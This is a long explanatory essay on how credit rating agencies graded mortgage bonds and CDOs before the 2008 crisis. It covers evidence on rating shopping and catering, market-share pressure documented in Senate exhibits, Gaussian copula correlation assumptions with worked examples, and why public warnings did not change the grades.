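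The first evidence suggested that issuers shopped for lenient ratings. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), Benmelech and Dlugosz examined the securities inside 534 CDOs made largely of mortgage bonds. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and those rated only by S&P did worse than those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch. But more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz concluded that some shopping had probably taken place, and put much of the blame on statistical models that failed to allow for defaults happening together across the economy.

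Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves rather than the bonds inside them and found the opposite, that deals rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than deals rated by only one of them. Their sample covered 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Some held corporate loans or bonds instead of mortgage securities. Investors accepted a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on AAA tranches if both agencies had rated the deal. That was worth some $1.5 million on a typical CDO, or three times the fee for a rating. Yet the odds of an "event of default", a breach of conditions set out in the CDO's own documents, were roughly a third as high for deals that only one of the two agencies had rated.

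The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things at different times. Benmelech and Dlugosz's ratings data for these securities ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs to June 2010. Griffin and colleagues also repeated their test on CDOs made of asset-backed securities, the kind that Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied, and got much the same result. But only about one deal in nine had a grade from just one of the two big agencies, and those deals may have been unusual in other ways. Issuers may have sought a second grade for their more marginal deals, or sold the deals with two grades to less sophisticated buyers. The comparison is evidence against pure shopping, but by itself it is not strong evidence of catering.

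The better evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57%. When the researchers ran each set of assumptions through their copy of S&P's model, the share of the deal that qualified for AAA differed by an average of 6 percentage points. Moody's had the more lenient assumptions in 63% of cases.

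The two agencies' grades still nearly always matched. In the larger sample, among tranches that both had graded and at least one had rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% by value. Arturo Cifuentes, who worked at Moody's from 1996 to 1999, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he found such agreement suspicious. He expected the agencies to disagree more often because they used different models and measured different things.

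Griffin and colleagues traced the agreement to adjustments the agencies made outside their models. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically granted about 7 points more than its own model supported. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's added about 3.5. The agencies did not discuss their grades with each other, but a banker dealing with both could tell one what the other was prepared to offer.

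At both agencies, larger adjustments predicted more downgrades later, which is evidence against an innocent explanation for the adjustments. A good analyst should sometimes overrule a model, and S&P's analysts may have known things about a deal that its model left out and Moody's model captured. But grades adjusted for that reason should have held up well. Where S&P had originally judged the assets riskier than Moody's had, it also later cut its grades further than Moody's did. Each agency seems to have eventually returned to the opinion it had held before the deal closed.

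Catering does not fully explain the pattern, because S&P also tended to grant less AAA than its model supported when Moody's model was stricter, though no competitor was pressing it to do so. Griffin and colleagues suspect that banks usually designed deals around Moody's model and left S&P to adjust. Actual AAA shares differed from those implied by Moody's model by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for S&P's.

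### How far S&P departed from its own model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA share of 916 CDOs with the share that S&P's model supported. The actual share was larger by 12.1 percentage points on average, and 84% of S&P's adjustments to the model's figure were upward.

The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments from S&P. For the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, but S&P granted 69.4%. For the top fifth, S&P granted 85.3%, almost exactly what the model supported. Manager quality and extra protection against losses did not explain the adjustments, so S&P does not appear to have been rewarding those features. A simpler explanation is that buyers and bankers had come to expect CDOs to be mostly AAA, and S&P found a way to meet that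 expectation. CDOs with larger adjustments again suffered more downgrades, and the 2012 version of the study by Griffin and Tang reports that the adjustments made AAA tranches increasingly large over time.

Griffin and Tang also found that S&P did not apply its own default standard for AAA. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met that standard, and more than 90% met only the standard for AA. This added about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, less than the adjustments did. They estimate that the AAA tranches would have earned BBB on average if S&P had followed both its model and its standard.

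Comparing two departments at S&P helps isolate the effect of its incentives. The ratings group dealt with the bankers and rated new CDOs. The surveillance group monitored the same CDOs afterwards, using the same model, but did not have to win the business. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared the two groups' assumptions for 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the original rating.

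The surveillance group was more pessimistic than the ratings group. Its estimate of how far defaults would occur together was about 15% higher on average. It rated the quality of the assets at least one notch (one step on the rating scale) lower for 37% of the CDOs, and at least one notch higher for only 10%. Its more pessimistic figures also predicted later downgrades. Some pools were incomplete when the ratings group graded them, so their assets could have changed, but the gap also appeared in pools that were full or nearly full. It existed before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007, too.

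Griffin and Tang then asked whether the gap was large enough to change a grade. Under S&P's test, a tranche qualified for AAA if its break-even default rate was at least as high as the scenario default rate. The break-even rate is the highest share of the pool that can default before the tranche misses a payment. The scenario rate is the share that would default in a disaster as rare as the default of a AAA corporate bond. With the surveillance group's scenario rates, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the test. The break-even rates still came from the ratings group because surveillance reports did not include them, and Griffin and Tang think this probably made the count too low.

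S&P had not downgraded any of those failing tranches by the date of the first surveillance report. So at least part of the firm had less optimistic numbers within months of a deal's closing, but the AAA grades stayed in place. A difference in talent probably doesn't explain this, because the ratings group was generally reputed to be better paid and better staffed than the surveillance group. These figures don't show whether anyone who let those grades stand committed fraud.

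### Competition in simpler markets

Competition also appears to have loosened grades on ordinary company bonds, which were easier to value than CDOs. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, by Becker and Milbourn, examines the growth of Fitch as a third major agency. According to Griffin and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that competition from Fitch inflated the grades that Moody's and S&P gave to companies and reduced the quality of those grades, but found no support for shopping. This would be expected if shopping depends on complexity and catering does not. Other researchers have found some shopping for company bonds near the border of investment grade, where a small difference of opinion has large legal consequences.

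The results for government bonds are more mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers the years 2000 to 2016 and reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher grades after Fitch gained market share, but lower grades after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Competition therefore does not always push grades up, and its effect depends at least partly on what the new rival offers and how closely regulators are watching.

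### Market share inside the agencies

The combined revenue of the three big agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. In the first half of 2007, the Moody's group that rated CDOs brought in over $200 million, about a fifth of the agency's revenue. Exhibits and testimony from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations partly show how this revenue affected the people who set the standards.

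Moody's gave at least one of its rating teams a market-share target. According to an internal email from December 2003, the derivatives team, which handled CDOs, had a 96% share for the year against a target of 95%. If issuers had picked two of the three agencies at random for every deal, each agency would have had a share of about 67%. To meet its target, the team could lose or refuse only one deal in twenty, even if more of them were bad.

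Investors seem to have valued Moody's name, so its large market share does not prove that it was lenient. They demanded a higher yield when S&P rated a CDO without Moody's, but no significantly higher yield when Moody's rated one without S&P. However, under a market-share target, a manager who loses a deal by justifiably refusing a rating has still failed. Kolchinsky, a managing director at Moody's, testified to an unspoken understanding that managers who lost market share would lose their jobs. In October 2007, a few days after Moody's had downgraded more than $33 billion of subprime bonds, he and other managing directors received an email showing that their share of CDO deals had fallen from more than 98% to 94%, and his manager demanded an explanation for the missing deals.

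S&P employees linked market share directly to rating criteria in their emails. In May 2004 one reported losing "a huge Mizuho RMBS deal" to Moody's because of S&P's criteria, and warned that the loss could affect future deals. That August, staff arranged to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". An agency learned quickly which deals it had lost by being strict, but it would take years to learn that its standards had been too loose.

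The delay to the new version of S&P's LEVELS model shows how this pressure could work alongside the shortages that Raiter blamed. According to a March 2005 email, S&P could have released version 6.0 months earlier if employees had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". That work used up some of the staff time that the new model needed. The email also said that S&P had known for some time that it needed to raise its requirements for subprime bonds graded B and BB, and for Alt-A bonds graded B, BB and BBB. It did not mention AAA bonds, so it is evidence of pressure on the lower grades but provides little evidence about the top one.

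Some employees objected. In June 2005 one wrote that changing criteria to win a deal was "putting the entire S&P franchise at risk" and that S&P should tell bankers its criteria were not negotiable. S&P did sometimes tighten its standards at a commercial cost. A May 2006 email said that a coming change to LEVELS could leave S&P's ratings five notches below Moody's and kill its residential mortgage business, but S&P still made a major revision that July. Bankers' requests did not always succeed either. When Merrill Lynch agreed to a fee in June 2007 on the understanding that Moody's would look for "some middle ground" on the ratings, Moody's replied that its analysis had nothing to do with fees.

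Concessions were hard to take back. In October 2006 a Moody's employee warned colleagues that bankers would use any concession against them in later deals. In another case that year, an employee preferred to keep the credit support a committee had already approved, because a large change would be hard to explain to Bear Stearns. A concession on one deal could become the starting point for the next without anyone deciding to lower the standard for both.

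The subcommittee chose these exhibits from a much larger number of documents, and a few lines from an email can mislead. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. But the emails are more persuasive because the pressures they describe fit the pattern in Griffin and Tang's figures, which do not depend on the subcommittee's selection.

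### Who got to say no

Richard Michalek, a lawyer who worked on CDO ratings at Moody's from 1999 to 2007, told the subcommittee that his group had become steadily less willing to refuse a deal as the company's share price and its revenue from complex securities rose. He said management's message had become "must say yes". He thought the threat of losing business to a rival was enough to change the group's behaviour, even if the rival never got the deal. If he is right, the number of deals lost would not reflect much of the pressure, because an agency that always gives way loses very few deals.

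Refusals had once been more common, according to two men who had worked at the agencies. Raiter recalled that in the late 1990s S&P declined for several years to rate Prudential Mortgage's deals because their payment structure did not meet its criteria. Cifuentes said that Moody's used to reject deals that made no sense, or rate them far below AAA. Both men were describing their own time at the agencies, so their memories may be too favourable.

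Bankers also tried to influence which analysts worked on their deals. Senator Levin said the subcommittee had seen bankers push to remove analysts who would not cooperate, and that the agencies had at times restricted analysts who challenged ratings or resisted bankers' demands. In a July 2007 exhibit about the choice of a Moody's analyst for a CDO called Brighton, a banker explained that another deal had plenty of cushion against losses, "so we did not really care that much" about who the analyst was. Kolchinsky told the senators that the analyst in question was extremely bright, and that the objection to her was that she asked a lot of very good questions. Banks had most reason to avoid a careful analyst on deals with little cushion, where careful analysis was most likely to change the grade.

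Other analysts lost or left their posts without any banker asking. Raiter said that when he showed managers the benefits of better rating criteria, they answered that revenue would fall, and an analyst then had to keep fighting or quit. He retired in 2005 out of frustration. Kolchinsky lost his post in October 2007, less than two months after he pressed his superiors to stop rating new CDOs using subprime ratings he knew Moody's was about to cut. Moody's moved him to a smaller, lower-paid job, which he believed was because he had put the quality of ratings ahead of market share.

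## 2003 to 2007: how CDOs turned one error into a shared one

The agencies also used their grades on mortgage bonds to grade CDOs. A CDO manager pooled mortgage bonds from many deals, often the BBB ones, and a bank sold new tranches of that pool, most of them graded AAA. To grade these tranches, analysts took a default probability for each bond from its existing grade, then modeled how many bonds might fail together, without re-examining the home loans. Any mistake in the mortgage bond grades therefore passed into the CDO grades, and tranching could make it much larger.

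The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed 77 people who worked in these markets, some of them before the crisis. His paper *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) traces the usual design to a 1999 deal by a team at Prudential Securities. Most early CDOs held corporate debt, and many of their investors lost money in the downturn of 2000 to 2002. Mortgage bonds had held up well, so they looked safer. By 2004, subprime mortgage bonds made up three-quarters or more of the pool in many CDOs of asset-backed securities, and in 2006 banks issued $307.7 billion of such CDOs.

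### Turning BBB bonds into AAA bonds

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff paired their hypothetical RMBS with a hypothetical CDO that buys the BBB tranches of many such RMBS. Those tranches absorb losses between 2% and 5% of each pool, and the CDO's AAA tranche has 24% credit support. A CDO that bought the whole BBB tranche from each of 20 pools of $1 billion would hold $600 million of BBB bonds and could sell $456 million of AAA bonds backed by them.

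Suppose every mortgage pool loses the same share, L. When L is between 2% and 5%, the BBB bonds lose (L − 2%) ÷ 3% of their value. The CDO's AAA tranche starts to lose money when the BBB bonds' loss passes 24%, which happens once L exceeds 2.72% (2% + 0.24 × 3%).

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB bonds | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranche | Loss on the RMBS AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
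| 2% | none | none | none |
| 2.72% | 24% | none | none |
| 3% | 33% | 12% | none |
| 4% | 67% | 56% | none |
| 5% | all | all | none |
| 20% | all | all | none |

Under the 2001 capital rule, a bank needed the same capital for either of the two AAA tranches, even though one could withstand pool losses of 20% and the other would be worthless at 5%.

The CDO looks much safer if the pools perform differently from one another. Suppose that, out of 100 equal pools, 20 lose 15% each and the other 80 lose 1% each, for an average loss of 3.8%. The BBB tranches of the 20 bad pools become worthless and the other 80 are untouched, so the CDO loses 20% of its bonds and its AAA holders lose nothing. If all 100 pools lose 3.8% instead, the total mortgage loss is the same, but the BBB bonds lose 60% of their value and the CDO's AAA holders lose 47% of their money. The case for giving a AAA grade to debt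 backed by BBB bonds therefore depended almost entirely on the belief that mortgage pools would not go bad together.

Real deals varied. Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis with data on 735 CDOs, found average credit support of 21.5% behind the AAA tranches. It fell from about 25% in 2002 to less than 15% in 2007, even as the bonds in the pools got worse. With 15% support, the staff's AAA tranche would start to lose money at pool losses of 2.45%. But bonds backed by subprime and similar loans made up only about a third of the average pool in the data. The rest included prime mortgage bonds, commercial property debt, credit-card debt and tranches of other CDOs. Many mortgage pools also took in more interest than they owed their bondholders, which absorbed some losses before they reached the BBB tranche. So 2.72% is not an estimate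 for any actual deal, but in CDOs built from thin BBB tranches, a small rise in pool losses did separate the first loss from total loss.

### Putting a number on failing together

The agencies estimated this risk with a Gaussian copula. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Gaussian Copula and Modelling Practices in Investment Banking*, describe a family of such models, which estimate the probability distribution of losses on a pool of loans or bonds. The simplest version, by the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, gives each bond a hidden score. Part of the score is a common factor, Z, which stands for the state of the economy and is the same for every bond. The rest is the bond's own luck. Both follow the standard bell curve, and a bond defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, set so that its overall chance of default is p. The correlation, ρ, determines how much the common factor counts.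 (In the earlier two-bond example, ρ was the correlation between the defaults themselves. Here it is the correlation between the scores.)

For any given state of the economy, only the bonds' own luck remains uncertain. In a large pool that luck averages out, so the share of bonds that default is:

p(Z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Z)/√(1−ρ))

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the probability of landing below it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a position.

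In June 2006, S&P's CDO model assumed a 0.488% chance that a BBB asset-backed security would default within three years. Rounding this to 0.5% puts the cut-off, Φ⁻¹(p), at −2.576. With a correlation of 0.3 and a one-in-1,000 downturn (Z = −3.09), the default rate is Φ((−2.576 + 0.548 × 3.09) ÷ 0.837) = Φ(−1.055), or 14.6%. A AAA tranche with 24% credit support would take no losses, even if the defaulted bonds paid nothing.

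The same calculation with other correlations gives very different results.

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of bonds that default in a one-in-1,000 downturn | Chance that the AAA tranche loses any money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6% | about 1 in a billion |
| 0.3 | 14.6% | about 1 in 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 29% | about 1 in 600 |
| 0.8 | 66% | about 1 in 170 |

The average default rate is 0.5% in every row, so raising the correlation ρ only moves more of the risk to the senior tranche. At a correlation of 0.8, the AAA tranche is slightly more likely to lose some money than a single BBB bond is to default, though it would usually lose a smaller share.

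A wrong default probability could do even more damage to a CDO than a wrong correlation, which has had much of the blame for the failure of CDOs. If the true chance of default is 5% instead of 0.5% and the correlation stays at 0.3, the AAA tranche has a 1 in 37 chance of losing money. That is worse than raising the correlation to 0.8 and leaving the chance of default at 0.5%. S&P's figure for BBB bonds turned out to be too low by far more than a factor of ten, since over half of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted by July 2009.

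### Small errors, tranched twice

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated how much an error in these inputs would change the grades. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which would earn it a BB grade. A bond that defaulted paid back half its value. In each pool, a junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a mezzanine (middle) tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche took the rest. The correlation between bond defaults was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. The senior tranche, 88% of each deal, earned AAA, and the mezzanine tranche earned BBB.

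Coval and his co-authors then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool at the same points. This time, everything above the first 6% of losses earned a AAA rating. After two rounds, almost 94% of the value of the original BB bonds had been repackaged as AAA bonds.

A CDO made of other CDOs, called a CDO-squared, is a second round of tranching. An ordinary mortgage CDO is in effect the same thing, because the RMBS in it had already been tranched once. A CDO made of tranches from mortgage CDOs was a third round.

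The grades changed as follows when one input was wrong and the others were right.

| Tranche | As designed | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round senior | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| First-round mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
| Second-round senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Second-round mezzanine | AAA | BBB | below the scale | B |

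With a default probability of 7.5%, the original bonds would still have been rated BB. An error too small to change their grade was enough to lower the second-round mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche lost half its expected payoff, while the first-round senior tranche fell to A but lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff. The top grades cover such a narrow range of risk that a bond can lose its AAA rating and still be quite safe.

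The second-round senior tranche seems sturdy until the default probability reaches 12.5%, when its rating falls from AAA to B. But Coval and colleagues chose their figures to resemble structured finance in general, not any particular market, and they kept the correlation between pools at zero throughout. That was far too low for pools of American mortgages made in the same few years, so the simulation probably overstates the strength of a mortgage CDO's senior tranches.

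They suggest that agencies should treat their inputs as uncertain instead of relying on a single best estimate, and accept that far fewer bonds would then earn AAA. In the earlier copula example, suppose an agency is 90% sure that BBB bonds have a 0.5% chance of default, but allows a 10% chance that the figure is 5% for all of them. At a correlation of 0.3, the AAA tranche's chance of losing money rises from 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 350. Adding more BBB bonds to the pool would not help, because if the agency has misjudged one, it has misjudged the rest. This was close to the actual situation, because lenders across the subprime market had stopped collecting soft information.

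Pooling also changed when losses would occur. A company can fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, even in a good year for the economy. A large pool averages out such failures and leaves mainly the risk of a general slump. A bank that held AAA tranches from 50 different CDOs was therefore exposed to largely the same risk in all of them. Coval, Jurek and Stafford compare senior tranches to insurance against an economic catastrophe, and argue that investors should have demanded much higher yields on them than on corporate bonds with the same grade. The grades did not reflect whether defaults were likely to come in a slump.

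### Why the agencies made the same mistake

S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs. Both adopted Gaussian copulas, S&P from November 2001 and Moody's, more selectively, from May 2004. They also assumed similar correlations between mortgage bonds. According to MacKenzie, S&P used 0.3 for two securities backed by the same type of loan. Moody's started from 0.22 for subprime mortgage bonds and typically added 0.1 if they were issued in the same year. Fitch seems to have used 0.55, but it ran its model one year at a time, which reduced the effect of the higher correlation, so it may have been no stricter in practice. Its share of CDO ratings had also fallen to around 15% by 2006 and 2007. Investors usually expected two ratings on a CDO, but the second was a weak check on the first when both agencies used similar models and correlations.

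The choice of 0.3 was less reckless than it now looks. S&P had too few defaults on asset-backed securities to estimate a reliable figure, so it seems to have borrowed the one it used for companies in the same industry. S&P had chosen that figure partly because it gave results consistent with its older rules. Measured losses on pairs of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had an average correlation of only 0.06, which made 0.3 seem cautious. But house prices had kept rising even through the recession of 2001, so the loss record did not include a broad fall in house prices. In 2001, subprime mortgage bonds also typically made up only 30% to 40% of a CDO's pool. S&P's analysts could defend 0.3 for those CDOs, but bankers later built CDOs for which it was badly wrong.

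CDOs also started out with strikingly similar shares of AAA debt, Barnett-Hart found, even though their assets and the banks that arranged them varied widely. In *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, Benmelech and Dlugosz report a similar uniformity among CDOs made of corporate loans. If better and worse pools get much the same AAA share, buyers can learn little from that share about which deal is safer, and many deals will run into trouble at about the same level of mortgage losses.

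### The buyers who used to check

For years, the BBB tranche had been the hardest part of an RMBS to sell, which gave its buyers considerable power. A bank would often try to place the BBB bonds first, knowing it could easily sell the AAA bonds "to people who don't want to think", as one of MacKenzie's interviewees put it. BBB buyers were more careful because they were close to the first losses. Some had built their own default models. They could ask for the electronic records of individual loans, and as late as 2001 to 2003 they might have a week to study them. If they found too many risky loans, they could refuse to buy until the bank changed the pool.

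The bond insurers and real estate investors who used to buy BBB subprime bonds were an independent check on the rating agencies. Barnett-Hart describes how demand from CDOs pushed down the yields on these bonds until those investors no longer found them worth buying. The CDO managers who replaced them were often less strict. By late 2006, CDOs were taking about 90% of newly issued BBB subprime tranches, and buyers who once had a week to study the loans often had less than a day.

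Some managers tried to be selective. One told MacKenzie that his firm avoided bonds from the lender Ameriquest because he thought its lending standards were low. Another had set up expensive tools that let his firm do much of the analysis in an hour or two. But a manager with a mandate to fill a CDO had to buy something. A traditional investor compared a bond's yield with its risk and could decline to buy if the yield was too low. For a CDO, the yield only had to exceed what the bank would pay the holders of the new tranches, most of which would carry a AAA grade. The grade on the CDO therefore helped set the price of the mortgage bonds inside it, and left little reason for anyone to pay for further analysis of the loans.

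Barnett-Hart also found that agencies later downgraded subprime bonds inside CDOs further than those outside them. This is consistent with careless buyers attracting the worst bonds, but she warns that the difference might arise because CDOs held mostly lower tranches, which did worst everywhere. MacKenzie thinks it plausible that the loss of the old BBB buyers made it easier for lenders to lower their standards, but he calls this a hypothesis, because falling house prices and other sources of demand for mortgage bonds also played a part.

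### Two teams and the gap between them

MacKenzie's explanation of the bad grades starts with how the agencies organised their work. One group rated mortgage bonds and another rated CDOs. When bankers began to put mortgage bonds into CDOs, the CDO group rated the new product and accepted the other group's grades on the bonds, just as it already accepted colleagues' grades on corporate bonds. This saved a great deal of work and required no new model.

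The arrangement gave credit for diversification twice. The mortgage group rewarded pools that spread their loans across many states, because a slump in one city would then do little harm, so issuers spread their loans as widely as they could. The CDO group then gave further credit for holding bonds from many pools, although every pool already covered much of the country. Combining bonds from a hundred companies removes a lot of risk because each company has its own problems, but a hundred national mortgage pools share the same main risk, a fall in house prices everywhere, so combining their bonds removes very little. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report describes the hope that good loans in one region would make up for losses in another.

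Each group could therefore follow its usual methods competently and still help produce a bad AAA grade. The mortgage group had no reason to ask what would happen if someone filled a pool with the BBB bonds it rated, and the CDO group had no reason to recheck a grade its colleagues had already approved.

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency, out of curiosity, modelled the mortgages in many pools and allocated the losses to the BBB tranches. They found a correlation between those tranches of about 0.8 instead of 0.3. In the simple copula example above, that difference makes the AAA tranche about 40 times more likely to lose money. They never wrote up the work because CDOs of mortgage bonds were not their responsibility at the time and they knew their method was crude.

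The best evidence for MacKenzie's account is a comparison with CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs. For these, one group was responsible for both layers. It merged the underlying corporate debts into a single pool and analysed them together, which avoided counting diversification twice. Agencies earned fees from both products, so fees alone cannot explain why they were careful with one and not the other. Part of the difference may have been practical, though, because merging a few hundred corporate debts is much easier than merging the loans behind a hundred mortgage pools. MacKenzie's interviewees still thought a full analysis of those loans was barely feasible.

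The banks' own investments also suggest that many people believed the ratings. In late 2006 and early 2007, a trading group at Morgan Stanley bet $2 billion that BBB mortgage bonds would default. To cover the bet's running cost, it took on at least $16 billion of exposure to AAA tranches of CDOs that largely held the same kind of bonds. If the traders were right about the BBB bonds, the AAA tranches were likely to fail too. The position eventually lost about $9 billion. Around the same time, Merrill Lynch could have passed $2 billion of its AAA CDO exposure to Morgan Stanley, but refused over a price difference of about $800,000 a year.

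This account has limits. The people MacKenzie interviewed at the agencies were mainly CDO specialists, who had good reason to remember the error as an honest mistake. He found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger and ignored it for the fees, but he also says it is very hard to determine how much deliberate calculation mattered relative to routine. The division of work explains why the model was too generous, but not why S&P often gave AAA ratings to even more of a CDO than its model supported. The agencies also had little commercial reason to test the correlation they assumed. One interviewee said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage bonds unprofitable, so a careful estimate would have ended one of the agencies' most lucrative lines of business.

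The error could drive the market's growth without anyone understanding it. Bankers looked for products that would earn high ratings from cheap assets. Repackaging corporate debts into CDOs yielded little profit when an agency analysed those debts, and that market stayed small. CDOs of mortgage bonds were profitable largely because the agencies' methods overstated their safety, and bankers made more of them for as long as the profit lasted.

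## 2003 to mid-2007: why warnings and market prices did not correct the grades

Many observers, including the rating agencies, warned publicly of trouble in the mortgage market. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told Congress that his firm had been publishing warnings about growing risks since July 2003. In September 2005, S&P published *Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?*, on who would suffer most if mortgage defaults surged.

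Official warnings began in 2004, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The FBI reported that mortgage fraud was becoming more common and more complex. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation warned of losses on loans to subprime and heavily indebted borrowers. In 2005, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's annual survey of bank lending found that banks had, on net, loosened their standards for retail loans for the first time in the survey's history.

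Most of these warnings gave an investor little reason to reject a AAA bond. Extra credit support could make up for worse loans, and Moody's said it had adjusted its assumptions. The FDIC also thought a nationwide plunge in house prices was unlikely.

A much more threatening forecast came in October 2006, when Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Economy.com, wrote that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. He expected falls of 10% or more in nearly 20 metropolitan areas, according to the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A national fall could make mortgage pools fail together. Economy.com was a separate subsidiary, and the Moody's unit that graded mortgage bonds went on issuing Aaa grades in large numbers.

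The commission said in its January 2011 final report that warning signs had been "ignored or discounted" (HousingWire, *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*). Some people did ignore the warnings, but even those who took them seriously had few ways to change a grade.

### How rising prices hid bad loans

Suppose a family borrows the full $200,000 price of a house and then falls behind on the payments. If prices rise by 10% a year, the house is worth $242,000 after two years. Even if the debt has grown to $205,000, another lender may offer a new loan of $215,000, which is enough to pay off the old loan and the fees. The old loan then appears in its mortgage pool's records as repaid early and in full. If the price stays at $200,000, no careful lender will refinance the debt, and selling the house will not raise enough to repay it.

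A bad loan could therefore look like a good one as long as prices kept rising quickly. In the five years before 2006, the median house price rose 50% after inflation, or about 8% a year. Many borrowers depended on that growth. According to a *Barron's* report cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 43% of first-time buyers put no money down in 2005, and interest-only loans had grown from 0.6% of new mortgages and home equity loans in 2000 to about a third. More than $2.5 trillion of adjustable-rate mortgages were due to reset to higher rates in 2006 and 2007.

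When a borrower avoided default by refinancing, the new loan often went into a new pool, whose bonds also needed good grades to sell. So the good record of a 2003 pool could depend partly on the agencies grading a 2005 pool generously. An analyst who checked the old grades against actual defaults would have found them sound, partly because the lending that the grades encouraged was still preventing defaults.

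More data did not necessarily improve the rating models. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and fitted an equation that predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. Its analysts found this counter-intuitive and left the result out of their model. The pattern could have arisen because borrowers refinanced before their rates rose, though the subcommittee does not explain it.

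Once house prices stopped rising, refinancing could no longer rescue struggling borrowers. At the start of 2007, prices were only about 2% below their national peak, yet nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent, a rate 68% higher than a year earlier. An unusually large number of borrowers were defaulting within three months of taking out the loan, too soon for refinancing to help them.

Moody's still did not conclude that its higher grades were wrong. In April 2007 it projected losses of 6% to 8% on most pools of 2006 subprime loans, but expected few downgrades of bonds rated A or higher unless losses went well above that range. In the commission staff's example, a 5% loss was enough to wipe out a CDO of BBB bonds. Real subprime deals usually had more protection, but CDOs still had little room for error at the losses Moody's projected. In March, Moody's had tested a CDO made only of subprime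 bonds. It found that every tranche would be downgraded if 10% of the bonds defaulted at once and the rest fell four notches, but said this scenario was not a forecast.

### New standards for new deals only

S&P and Moody's tightened their standards for new deals but mostly did not regrade old ones. S&P's July 2006 revision required 40% more protection for subprime BBB bonds. Moody's later told the Senate that the protection it required had risen by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Neither agency ran its outstanding subprime bonds through the revised models in 2006 or the first half of 2007, although both charged issuers annual fees to keep grades under review.

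If a BBB bond used to need 5% credit support, a 40% increase means it now needs 7%. A bond issued in June with 5% would keep its BBB, while an identical bond issued in August would get a lower grade. Cifuentes told the senators that the increase created two classes of security and that the market was not told. The increase also affected CDOs, because an analyst who took default probabilities from the letter grades would treat a June BBB with 5% support and an August BBB with 7% as equally safe.

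The agencies told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a pool's actual payments were a better guide to its future than a statistical model. That is sensible for older loans in a steady market, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and refinancing had made the record of the rest look better than it was. Moody's monitoring relied heavily on how many borrowers had already missed payments. Suppose 5% of a pool is 90 days late, 60% of such loans eventually default, and each default loses half the debt. Those loans then add 1.5 percentage points to the pool's expected loss. Borrowers who are still paying, but cannot afford next year's higher interest rate, add very little to that estimate.

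In an internal message in October 2005, an S&P manager also gave more practical reasons: a shortage of staff, the lack of suitable models in the surveillance group, and concern about how much wholesale changes would disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts told the subcommittee that these were the real reasons. According to a July 2007 email from a senior executive, the surveillance group could downgrade a bond only after the bond had suffered actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time.

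The question of how to treat old deals also delayed stricter standards for new ones. S&P's CDO group appeared ready to introduce a revised model in the summer of 2005, but it spent more than another year arguing over what to do about CDOs it had already graded. The delay gave banks time to prepare. One trader mentioned a market rumor that issuers had crammed bad loans into deals in late June 2006 to beat S&P's revision. Banks also openly asked for extra time. In May 2007 Morgan Stanley sent Moody's a list of unfinished deals and thanked it for agreeing to grade them by the old method.

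### The cost of being strict alone

A rating agency could lose business when its competitors were more lenient. In 2003 Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage securities fell from 84% to 75%, which the manager Brian Clarkson attributed mainly to competitors easing their standards. When S&P lost the Mizuho deal in 2004, it had required at least 10% more credit support than Moody's. A bank could also threaten to take its business elsewhere before a new standard took effect. In 2006 a UBS banker warned S&P that its new model might lead UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs.

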